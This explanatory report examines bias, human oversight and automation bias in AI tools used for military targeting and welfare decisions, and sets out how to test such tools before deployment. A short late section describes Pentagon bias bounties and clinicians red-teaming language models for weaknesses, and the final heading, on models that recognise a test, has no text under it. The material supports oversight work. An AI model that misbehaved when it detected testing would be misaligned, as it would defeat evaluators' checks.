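The same arithmetic shows why being a man of fighting age is poor evidence of being a fighter. Suppose 25,000 of the adults are men between 18 and 40, and every fighter is one of them. A rule that treats all these men as suspects would find every fighter, but 92 per cent of the suspects would be civilians.

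### Why civil fairness measures transfer poorly

A welfare office may reasonably ask why its tool flags one group more often than another. In war, the law requires armed forces to distinguish fighters from civilians, and fighters may come mostly from one sex or ethnic group, so even an accurate tool may flag one group more often. Suppose an area has 50,000 men, including 1,900 fighters, and 50,000 women, including 100 fighters. A perfect tool would flag 3.8 per cent of the men and 0.2 per cent of the women. To flag equal numbers of each, it would have to miss 1,800 male fighters, wrongly flag 1,800 civilian women, or do some of both.

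Equal false positive rates make more sense, because they compare civilians with civilians. But if the tool correctly flags 90 per cent of fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilians of each sex, 58 per cent of the men it flags are civilians, compared with 97 per cent of the women. Equal rates also don't limit the total harm. An army could remove the gap between districts by letting the false positive rate rise to 15 per cent everywhere, which would put 14,700 civilians on the list instead of 6,860. The three duties protect each civilian, regardless of how people in other groups are treated.

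All these measures depend on someone eventually learning whether the tool was right. A welfare investigator can compare a claim with bank records, but after an air strike an army may never find out who the dead were. If it records every dead man of fighting age as a militant, the tool will appear to have made no mistakes about them. Usually, nobody checks the people the tool did not flag either. Better data could help, but SIPRI's experts warned that collecting it may require more surveillance of the local population. The army could also use the new data to choose targets.

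A benefit claimant can appeal, and if the appeal succeeds, the office learns that its tool made a mistake. People on a target list usually don't know they are on it, and they cannot appeal after a strike has killed them. Armed forces therefore have to find these errors themselves before they attack.

### Should weapons rules name bias?

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems, says that states should take measures to prevent and mitigate unintended bias "as much as possible", and says the same about automation bias. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to keep the references to bias. Ukraine's delegate described reducing bias as part of the duty to take precautions and asked to replace "should" with "must", according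 to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript.

Naming bias would give the people who buy and test weapons a specific problem to look for, which the three duties only imply. But the draft covers weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, so it would not cover a system that only recommends targets to officers, as Lavender reportedly did. The draft is also not binding. A UN conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

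Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, objects to the term "bias mitigation". International law prohibits discrimination absolutely, Kgomosotho argues, but the term suggests that some discrimination is acceptable if a state has tried to reduce it. A state could then defend a discriminatory system by showing that it is less biased than the last one. Kgomosotho also objects to "unintended engagements", a Pentagon term for attacks on people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, arguing that it makes unlawful attacks sound like technical faults.

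The warning about excuses is plausible, but the legal argument is overstated. The draft presents its measures as additions to states' legal obligations, so on paper it does not lower them. SIPRI also finds it unclear whether the law of war's ban on discrimination, which plainly protects prisoners, applies to the choice of targets. And a mistaken attack can be lawful, depending largely on whether the attackers took every feasible precaution. A rule could meet part of Kgomosotho's objection by stating that efforts to reduce bias never excuse a breach of the three duties.

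Because nobody can remove bias completely, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots instead calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, in a statement to the expert group titled *Box IV* (2026). Most of the experts SIPRI consulted favoured a similar limit, which would allow autonomous weapons to attack only things that are military by nature, such as a weapons depot. They could not attack a temporary command post, because recognising one depends on interpreting what people do there. This limit would prevent many of the errors described above, but only in autonomous weapons.

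### Could better tools protect civilians?

People who favour these tools can reply that human judgement is biased too, as the treatment of young men as suspects shows. On the USS Vincennes, Aegis data correctly showed the airliner climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, while the crew reported a descending F-14. In the example above, a tool that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of civilians instead of 5 per cent would put 980 of them on the list rather than 4,900. SIPRI notes the view that software could also support proportionality assessments, for example by estimating the number of civilians nearby and recommending a weapon with a smaller radius.

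Woodcock and Dorsey answer that comparing AI with error-prone humans ignores how the two work together. Software speeds up targeting and increases the number of targets, which leaves officers less time to notice mistakes. They cite reports that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. Even a large gain in accuracy may not make up for the increase in targets. If 20 out of 100 strikes hit the wrong people, and a new tool halves the error rate but allows 400 strikes in the same period, the number of wrong strikes rises from 20 to 40.

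Acheson says that there is no evidence of benefits so far, only assertions. The Vincennes case shows that a crew can be wrong even when its system's data is right, but one incident cannot show that these tools save lives overall. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where most of the rise in recorded deaths came from the larger number of strikes. Armed forces that want to prove the benefit would need to count civilian deaths per campaign as well as per strike, because deaths per campaign can rise even when a tool reduces deaths per strike.

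## Does a human reviewer catch the errors?

Rules for AI in government, from benefits offices to targeting cells, usually depend on a human reviewer who can reject wrong outputs, but that reviewer can also reject correct ones. Whether review reduces errors depends on how often the reviewer does each and how often the tool is wrong.

### The arithmetic of review

Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to suspend a payment. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the tool is wrong, *a* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts, and *r* the share of correct outputs that she overturns. The share of final decisions that are wrong is

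*e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *r*.

Suppose the tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and the reviewer accepts 60 per cent of its wrong outputs and overturns 5 per cent of its correct ones. She catches 40 errors and misses 60, but she also overturns 45 of the 900 correct outputs. That leaves 105 errors, a rate of 10.5 per cent, which is slightly worse than the 10 per cent without her.

| Tool wrong (*e*) | Wrong outputs accepted (*a*) | Correct outputs overturned (*r*) | Final error rate |
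|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 5% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 1% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 30% | 5% | 7.5% |
| 30% | 60% | 5% | 21.5% |
| 2% | 60% | 5% | 6.1% |

Review lowers the error rate only when

*r* < (1 − *a*) × *e* / (1 − *e*).

The more accurate a tool is, the smaller the share of its correct outputs a reviewer can overturn before she does more harm than good. If a tool is wrong 30 per cent of the time, a reviewer who catches 40 per cent of its errors can overturn up to 17 per cent of its correct outputs and still improve the results. If the tool is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, the same reviewer does more harm than good once she overturns more than about 1 correct output in 120.

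Mistakes are seldom equally bad, but a count of errors gives them all equal weight. If the 1,000 outputs were all recommendations to attack someone, the first reviewer in the table would cut the number of civilians attacked from 100 to 60, but also spare 45 fighters. An army should want her as a reviewer even though she makes more mistakes in total than the tool.

### How reviewers treat right and wrong outputs

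Experiments in medicine give some idea of *a*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' share of correct ratings fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent. For very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82 to 46 per cent. If every wrong rating came from following the suggestion, *a* was about 80 per cent for the first group and 55 per cent for the second. The true values are probably lower, because roughly a fifth of ratings were wrong anyway.

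Reviewers also reject good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for those with access to a language model and 74 per cent for those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. Some physicians may have asked it poor questions rather than rejected good answers, so the trial does not measure *r* directly. But models have improved a great deal since then, so a reviewer now loses more by discarding a correct answer.

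Both failures appeared in a large experiment reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). In it, 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants. Some had no AI. Others had either a "generic" system that took account of gender and nationality or a "fair" one that ignored both, and were told which. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either system. But when the AI rated one applicant much higher, those using it chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and they earned no more than people without AI.

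Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women, but with the generic system, which favoured men, they discriminated against women. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one. The fair system removed the gender gap, but the preference for some nationalities remained because reviewers overrode the system in favour of applicants they already preferred. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness.

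### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies, mostly laws and official guidance. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, a restriction that an agency can avoid by having somebody click a button. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green argues that the policies all assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, and that nearly all the evidence contradicts this. Police in London, for example, judged live face-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do override risk scores, but often to jail people whose scores favored release, and they do this more often when the defendant is Black.

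Human reviewers may miss errors because the job itself is too hard. Agencies buy a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its bad predictions, which is harder than making their own. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling in *State v. Loomis* (2016) contains a similar contradiction. The court allowed judges to consult the COMPAS risk score when sentencing, but upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that a score is useless if it is not allowed to change any decision.

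Green's second criticism is that these policies legitimise bad tools. An agency can praise an algorithm as more accurate than people, then answer critics by pointing to the people who check it. When Detroit police arrested a man over a false face match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Green argues that officials who don't trust a tool without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

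Green would therefore reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify its use in writing and show by experiment that staff can oversee it and decide better with it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. The German economic research institute ZEW (2023) likewise recommends that regulators test human oversight and not rely on it where it fails.

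Green's proposal is stronger than the claim that oversight almost never works. Green cites an evaluation of a child-protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Grimon and Mills's later trial found fewer child injuries when staff could see a risk score. Child-protection staff can correct a score using details from callers that it may leave out. A judge who overrides a score may also be weighing something it doesn't predict, so not every override that lengthens detention is a mistake. Grimon and Mills's trial shows that an agency can produce the kind of evidence Green asks for.

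### The reply: change the conditions

Kahn agrees that putting a human in the loop creates a false sense of security, but she thinks armed forces are unusually well placed to do better because they control training, doctrine and how thoroughly engineers test a system before use. She, Horowitz and Samotin point to the West Point cadets, who followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did, though their training may not be the reason. But the cadets seemed as reluctant as civilians to take correct advice, so Kahn and colleagues conclude that over-trust and aversion may need separate remedies. In the formula, a course that lowers *a* may leave *r* unchanged.

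The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Green accepts that training and design can help, and Kahn and colleagues, in their Georgetown brief, accept that mishaps can still happen after both, especially under stress. But Green would keep the tool out of use until somebody has shown that the reviewers can do their job, while Kahn and colleagues warn against adopting AI too slowly as well as too carelessly.

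Training and design don't help a reviewer whose managers don't want her to disagree. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, describes a Polish system that sorted job seekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records against welfare claims, staff had the power and knowledge to stop false debt notices. But their targets rewarded the number of notices they sent, and many processed them without proper review.

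### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can require reviewers to record their own answer before seeing the tool's, to wait for its advice, or to ask for it. Psychologists call these measures cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people, three forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations. The designs most helped people who enjoy mental effort. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, which matters in offices where staff can bypass them.

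These results do not hold for every task. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which none of three forcing measures reduced bias from AI recommendations. Answering first protects reviewers only if they have good grounds for their answer. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft test also had to answer first, and many still switched to the wrong answer afterwards.

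Deciding first also leaves a record of what the official thought before the tool could influence her. An agency can later compare the two answers and estimate *a* and *r* for its own staff. But she must do the whole task herself, which loses much of the time the tool was supposed to save. An office could require it for a random sample of cases and for those with the most serious consequences.

### Explanations

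An explanation can make an error easier to see or make a wrong answer more persuasive. *AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the output took less effort than solving the problem alone. In an experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices were significantly less accurate when they received a wrong recommendation with an easily understood explanation.

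The form of the explanation also affects over-reliance. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and members of the public on judgements about tutoring. It found that written reasoning significantly increased over-reliance, while highlighting the relevant passages had no notable effect. On this evidence, highlighting the relevant lines of a benefit file would be safer than adding written reasoning, though it may not help staff catch more errors.

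### Confidence displays

The EDPS recommends that systems show a confidence level for each output, which could in principle help reviewers choose which cases to check. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and marks 200 cases as uncertain, including 80 of the errors. A reviewer with time to check 200 cases carefully would examine 80 errors if she checked the marked cases, compared with about 20 if she picked cases at random.

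A caseworker who sees a confidence score such as "82 per cent" may not know what to do differently. Confidence scores also don't reflect errors that the tool cannot detect. For example, a system can assign high confidence to an outdated record that labels a school as a military site, because the record itself is clear.

More general warnings may also help. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a guide for British public bodies, cites early evidence from simulated trials that telling judges about the low accuracy of risk tools may counteract some automation bias. But a general warning does not indicate which outputs are wrong, so it could raise *r* as well as lower *a*.

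### Training and time

Experienced reviewers catch more of an AI's errors, but they still miss many. When given wrong suggestions, very experienced radiologists did better than beginners but still got more than half of the mammograms wrong. In *AI Knows Best?*, when the AI's answer was wrong, tutors who saw only that answer were wrong 66 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent for members of the public. A short training course would probably make less difference than a career's experience. Green cites older research in which automation bias persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to verify.

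Practice with a tool doesn't reliably teach people when to ignore it. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Spatola argues that training should address how people make decisions rather than how to operate the tool, and that agencies should test whether staff still notice failures after long use. People may need feedback to learn when to ignore a tool. Gaudeul's participants complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had been right, and few caseworkers ever find out either.

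Giving reviewers more time is the simplest remedy and the least tested. The EDPS advises giving them enough time for the judgement they have to make, since confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than deciding whether it shows an offence. But more time does not guarantee better decisions, as the physicians with a language model spent nearly nine minutes on each case and did hardly better than those without it. Extra time is most likely to help where a reviewer has other evidence to consult, such as payslips or a recent satellite image. It also adds to staff costs, since spending twenty minutes on each of 10,000 claims takes about 3,300 hours, or roughly two full-time posts.

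### When endorsement is unlawful

A reviewer who always agrees with an AI tool may be breaking the law, even when the tool is right. In British administrative law, when Parliament gives a power to a minister, she and her department may not hand it to an outsider unless the legislation allows this. They also may not "fetter" their discretion, for instance by following a policy without considering the case in front of them. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that uncritical reliance on an algorithm probably breaks these rules. An official fetters her discretion if she treats the score from her department's own algorithm as final. If an outside company's software in effect makes the decision, she may have delegated it unlawfully.

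Zerilli and colleagues cite no British judgment on this point, but an older case suggests how a court might reason. In *H Lavender and Son v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), which is unrelated to the Israeli system, the housing minister refused permission to extract gravel from good farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The High Court quashed the refusal because he had in effect let the agriculture minister decide. By analogy, a caseworker may give weight to a fraud score, but she has not made a decision if she treats a high score as conclusive regardless of what the payslips show.

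It is difficult to prove that a tool unduly swayed a human reviewer in a particular case. Zerilli and colleagues found that legal challenges based on automation bias had not become a major concern in any of the six countries they looked at, which included France, the United States and Australia. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains why proof is also difficult under the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A claimant needs to know what an unbiased decision would have been, and people disagree about that in matters such as fair hiring. The paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now.

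According to Green, European and British guidance warns that a decision may count as fully automated if reviewers agree with the tool too often. The rate of agreement is a poor test by itself. If a tool is wrong once in 100 cases, a perfect reviewer would overturn 1 per cent of its outputs. She would have to overturn at least four correct outputs in every 100 to meet a quota of 5 per cent. Notes of what she read and why she agreed would be better evidence that she had used her discretion.

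The most accurate arrangement can also be unlawful. Zerilli and colleagues advise agencies to bar staff from interfering with a system that clearly outperforms them, much as the US Navy has its pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch. But a minister cannot lawfully give up a discretion just because software would exercise it better. Parliament could openly authorise the automated decision. Otherwise, an agency can automate a calculation, such as adding up income, and have an official make the judgement that the statute requires.

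### Can a second AI check the first?

Agencies may prefer a second AI to an overworked human reviewer because it does not get tired and can examine every case. It helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the first AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and the second misses 20 per cent of errors at random. Then 20 errors get through. If half of the errors come from an outdated database that both systems use, the second AI misses all 50 of those and 10 of the others, so 60 get through.

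Language models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Buying the checker from another vendor is therefore only a partial solution. Giving the checker different evidence should help more. For example, it could compare the database entry with recent satellite images instead of rereading the entry.

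A checker that shares the first system's blind spots could still be useful for choosing which cases a person examines. In the example, it objects to 40 of the wrong outputs. If it also objects to 5 per cent of the 900 correct ones, the reviewer has 85 cases to examine instead of 1,000, and nearly twelve times as long for each. If she resolves all 85 correctly, the final error rate would be 6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the reviewer at the start of this section. The danger is in the 915 cases the checker does not flag. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, warns that reviewers treat the absence of a flag as evidence that nothing is wrong, when it may reflect only gaps in the system's training data. The 60 remaining errors would also fall mostly on people with outdated records, whose cases neither system can assess correctly.

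Maven now flags inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and soldiers have reason to want such a tool. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position, so Ramos authorised fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. It could have done so only if at least one feed contradicted the others.

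## How can these failures be tested before deployment?

Error rates differ so much between tools, offices and reviewers that an agency has to measure its own rather than rely on someone else's study, preferably before an error stops anyone's payment. In a thorough assessment, the agency first writes down how the tool could cause harm and to whom, how it will measure that harm, and how much it will accept. Staff then test the tool alone and with its users, run it without letting its output affect decisions, and finish with a limited pilot that has a rule for when to stop.

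A hypothetical benefits office receives 2,000 housing-benefit claims a month, about 100 of which contain an error that changes the payment. A vendor offers a tool that compares each claim with payroll records and marks those that seem to understate the claimant's income. A language model adds two sentences explaining the mark. The caseworker can then hold the first payment while she asks for more evidence.

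### Setting a limit before the results arrive

The office first writes down how the tool could hurt someone. In one example, a cleaner with two employers appears in the payroll records under two spellings of her name, so the tool counts some of her wages twice and flags her claim. The caseworker reads the tool's explanation and holds the payment without opening the payslips in the file, and the cleaner misses her rent. In another, a man enters his yearly pay in the box for monthly pay, so his income looks too high to qualify. The tool checks only for incomes that seem too low, so the caseworker sees no warning and refuses his claim.

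The first path mainly threatens people without savings who have several employers or whose names are spelled in several ways. The office doesn't record how often names vary, so it uses its record of who needed an interpreter as a rough substitute. People who need an interpreter make 80 claims a month, of which about 76 are sound.

For the first path, the office measures the rate of wrongful holds, meaning the share of people with sound claims whose payment a caseworker holds. In an audit of past decisions, this share was 3 per cent without the tool, so the office sets 3 per cent as the limit, both for all claimants and for interpreter users separately. For the second path, it measures the share of errors that caseworkers fail to notice and sets the limit at the current 45 per cent. It has to set both limits before the first test, because managers who have already paid the vendor might otherwise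 accept a result of 4 per cent.

### Testing the tool alone

The vendor measured the tool's accuracy on other people's claims, so the office draws a random sample of its own claims. Auditors work out the right answer for each claim without seeing the tool's output, and engineers then run the tool on the same claims. The results might, for example, show that the tool wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound claims from people who use interpreters and 5 per cent of sound claims from everyone else.

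The sample must be large enough to reveal such a gap. Testers usually ask for 80 per cent power, which means that they would detect a real gap of this size four times in five. They also usually accept a 5 per cent chance of reporting a gap when none exists. If *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two false positive rates and *m* is their average, the number of people needed in each group is

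*n* = [1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.842 × √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))]² / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)².

Detecting a difference between rates of 5 and 10 per cent takes about 435 people per group, all with sound claims, because the tool cannot wrongly mark anyone else. At 76 a month, collecting enough claims from interpreter users would take the office nearly six months. Adding people from the larger group would reduce the number of interpreter users needed, but only to about 185, even if the office knew the 5 per cent rate exactly. Lower rates require far more people. Detecting a difference between 1 and 2 per cent takes about 2,320 per group.

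For a minority with five sound claims a month, collecting 435 of them would take more than seven years. Several cities that use the same tool could pool their results. If they cannot, the office should publish the range of rates that fit its data instead of reporting that it found no difference. If the tool wrongly marks 3 of 40 people, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 20 per cent. Staff can also read those three files closely, which may reveal a cause, such as a misspelt name, that a significance test would not show.

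A test with no failures shows only that the failure rate is probably below some limit, which depends on the number of trials. If a tool fails in 1 per cent of cases, the chance that 300 independent trials all succeed is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 per cent. An office that sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 1 per cent. At 24,000 claims a year, a 1 per cent rate would mean 240 failures. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure rule out rates above 3/*n* at the same confidence level, so ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials.

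Testers can study rare failures with fewer test cases by constructing the conditions that cause them. Suppose the payroll record in one of every 200 claims belongs to a different person with the same name. The office can build 300 such claims. If the tool handles all of them correctly, it probably fails in fewer than 1 per cent of these mix-ups, or fewer than about one in 20,000 of all claims. An army could likewise build test records for buildings that have changed use, as the school at Minab had. To estimate the overall failure rate, testers need to know how common the condition is, and they can't use this method to find failures caused by conditions they didn't think to construct.

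### Planting errors to measure over-trust

A wrong mark harms a claimant only if a caseworker acts on it, so the office next tests the tool with its staff. Forty caseworkers each process 100 realistic files under their ordinary targets. The testers have planted wrong marks on five sound claims and removed the marks from five claims with errors. Another 40 caseworkers process the same files without the tool. Every file contains enough evidence to expose any planted error, as the easier rounds did in the aircraft test by Kahn and colleagues.

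The invented results might look like this:

| What the tool showed | Decisions | Caseworker wrong, with the tool | Caseworker wrong, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong mark on a sound claim | 200 | 80 (40%) | 16 (8%) |
| Right mark on a claim with an error | 400 | 40 (10%) | 180 (45%) |
| No mark on a claim with an error | 200 | 130 (65%) | 90 (45%) |
| No mark on a sound claim | 3,200 | 32 (1%) | 88 (2.75%) |

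The first row measures acceptance of wrong advice, and the second measures rejection of right advice. The office needs both, since a remedy for one can worsen the other. It also needs results from caseworkers working without the tool, because some of these files are confusing in themselves. In the first row, 8 per cent of caseworkers held the payment without seeing a mark, so the tool accounts for 32 of the 40 percentage points.

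The third row shows the silent failures, the errors that the tool left unmarked. Caseworkers missed 65 per cent of these, compared with 45 per cent when they had no tool. Overall they missed fewer errors with the tool (170 of 600, against 270), so it meets the office's second limit. But people like the man who entered his yearly pay are worse off than before, and an office that studied only how caseworkers react to marks would not have found this out.

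The office can now estimate wrongful holds by combining these results with the tool's own error rates. For most claimants, the tool wrongly marks 5 per cent of sound claims. Caseworkers hold 40 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the other sound claims, so 2.95 per cent of sound claims are wrongly held. For interpreter users the figure is 4.9 per cent, well over the limit. This estimate assumes that caseworkers treat marks alike for both groups, which testers can check by changing only the name on otherwise identical files. The office sends the tool back to the vendor. The vendor corrects the name matching, which lowers the false positive rate for interpreter users to 5 per cent, and adds a check for implausibly high incomes. The office then repeats both tests.

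The test results could mislead in two ways. The 200 decisions in the first row come from only 40 people, so one careless caseworker can account for five of them. If decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 200 decisions carry about as much information as 143 independent ones. Caseworkers who suspect a test may also look harder for errors than usual. Planting fewer errors makes the test more realistic, but the office then needs more files.

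### Lessons from trials with language models

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 46 physicians in dermatology that used the same answer-first design as the aircraft test. Each physician answered 16 questions and could revise after seeing a language model's answers and cited sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the model's correct answer in 64.3 per cent of 171 cases. When the model was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer in 64.6 per cent of 48 cases.

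In 25 of those 48 cases, the physician thought that none of the cited sources supported the model's wrong answer, and 23 kept their own answer. In the other 23, the physician thought that a source did support it, and only 8 kept their own. The physicians judged this support themselves, so difficult questions may have led them both to misjudge the sources and to change their answers. An agency could test whether citations themselves make staff more likely to accept a wrong answer by giving half its staff a wrong summary with a relevant-looking page reference, and the other half the same summary without one.

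Asking caseworkers for a first answer before they see the tool's mark is itself a safeguard against over-trust, so a test that does this may understate the problem. If caseworkers will see the mark as soon as they open a file, comparing them with colleagues who have no tool gives a more realistic result.

As with the West Point figures, published rates of automation bias depend on the total that researchers divide by. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology experts, reports a rate of about 7 per cent because wrong AI advice overturned 38 correct judgements out of 560, but that total includes judgements where the advice was right. In the 67 cases where experts changed their minds to follow the AI, 38 changes introduced an error and 29 corrected one. Time pressure did not change the 7 per cent rate but made the errors larger, so testers should record the size of each error as well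 as whether it happened.

Testers can also plant errors that follow a pattern, as a biased tool's errors would. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. There is less evidence for benefits offices. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which an accurate chatbot could help caseworkers answer factual questions.

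### A silent run and a pilot that can stop

Old files cannot show how the tool will handle new forms or new employers. The office therefore runs the corrected tool on live claims for six months without showing its output to caseworkers. Auditors check all 480 claims from interpreter users and a random sample of the rest. About 456 of the 480 should be sound, which is just enough to detect a gap between rates of 5 and 10 per cent. Amsterdam skipped this stage for its reweighted model. The silent run cannot test for over-trust, because caseworkers do not see the tool's marks.

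The pilot then runs in one district. Caseworkers may hold a payment for at most five working days, auditors review every hold within that time, and anyone who cannot pay their rent gets an emergency payment. The office keeps a random share of claims on the old procedure for comparison.

The office also decides in advance to stop the pilot if it counts 12 or more wrongful holds among 200 sound claims. At the 3 per cent limit, it should expect about six. A tool exactly at the limit would have only about a 2 per cent chance of being stopped. The chance rises to about 54 per cent for a tool that causes twice as many wrongful holds, and about 95 per cent for one that causes three times as many. The pilot can therefore catch a very harmful tool quickly, but it is a poor test of fairness, since only about eight of the 200 claims would come from interpreter users. The office should also name a manager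 who must switch the tool off at the twelfth wrongful hold, even if others ask for more time.

### Bias bounties and red-teaming

The procedure so far tests for harms that somebody has already imagined. To find others, the US defence department has used a bug bounty, a practice from computer security in which an organisation pays outsiders who report flaws. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024) reports that the department's first bias bounty ran from 29 January to 27 February 2024 and started with open-source chatbots. The firms ConductorAI and Bugcrowd oversaw it. According to MilitarySpot's *CDAO launches first DoD AI bias bounty*, members of the public could take part without coding experience, and the department paid them based on how the two firms scored their findings.

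The department later had its own medical staff try red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025) describes how more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts used fictional patients to test three language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. They reported over 800 possible weaknesses, including demographic biases, but the department gave few details and withheld the models' names.

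Those 800 findings don't measure how often the models fail, because the rate depends on how many prompts the participants wrote. If each wrote 20, about one prompt in five exposed a problem; if each wrote 200, about one in 50 did. Participants were also volunteers who were looking for problems, so their prompts would not resemble a normal day's work. The findings are more useful for identifying harm paths. The department planned to turn them into benchmark datasets (fixed sets of test questions that it could put to every future vendor) and to write a playbook for other parts of the department to run similar exercises.

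The Pentagon may not have enough testers or time for the slower stages of testing. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, points out that the Pentagon had recently halved its operational testing office. Khlaaf also says that proper testing and risk assessment typically take much longer than the timescales of four recent contracts for commercial AI models.

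### Missing data, new conditions and updates

Many agencies don't know their claimants' ethnicity and have to guess it from names or districts. Wrong guesses make the gaps in error rates between groups look smaller. Suppose a tool's true false positive rates are 10 per cent for one group and 5 per cent for another, but a fifth of the people assigned to each group belong to the other. The measured rates would be 9 and 6 per cent, and detecting that smaller gap takes about 1,210 people per group instead of 435. A voluntary survey of a few thousand claimants, stored separately from their files, would give better data, although people who distrust the agency may not answer.

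Conditions can also change after the last test. If a factory closes in October, hundreds of former workers may claim at once, with redundancy payments that look like wages in the payroll records. A silent run that ended in September would have included few such people. The office can watch for such changes by tracking the share of claims that the tool marks. A jump from 8 to 12 per cent is a good reason to audit a new sample, although it doesn't prove that the tool is wrong.

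A software update can make earlier test results obsolete, so even an update meant to reduce over-trust needs testing with users. A Georgetown brief by Kahn and colleagues describes Tesla's recall of two million cars in December 2023, which aimed to stop drivers from relying too much on automated steering. Tesla added new alerts and controls through a software update. Drivers received an optional written summary but no training, and they could ignore the new safety features. Four months later, the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into the update.

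The benefits office can keep its audited claims hidden from the vendor and rerun them after every update. If 30 of 900 outputs change, staff can read those 30 files in a day. Repeating the test with caseworkers takes a week, so the office might reserve it for updates that alter the screen, the explanations or a large share of the marks.

### Models that recognise a test

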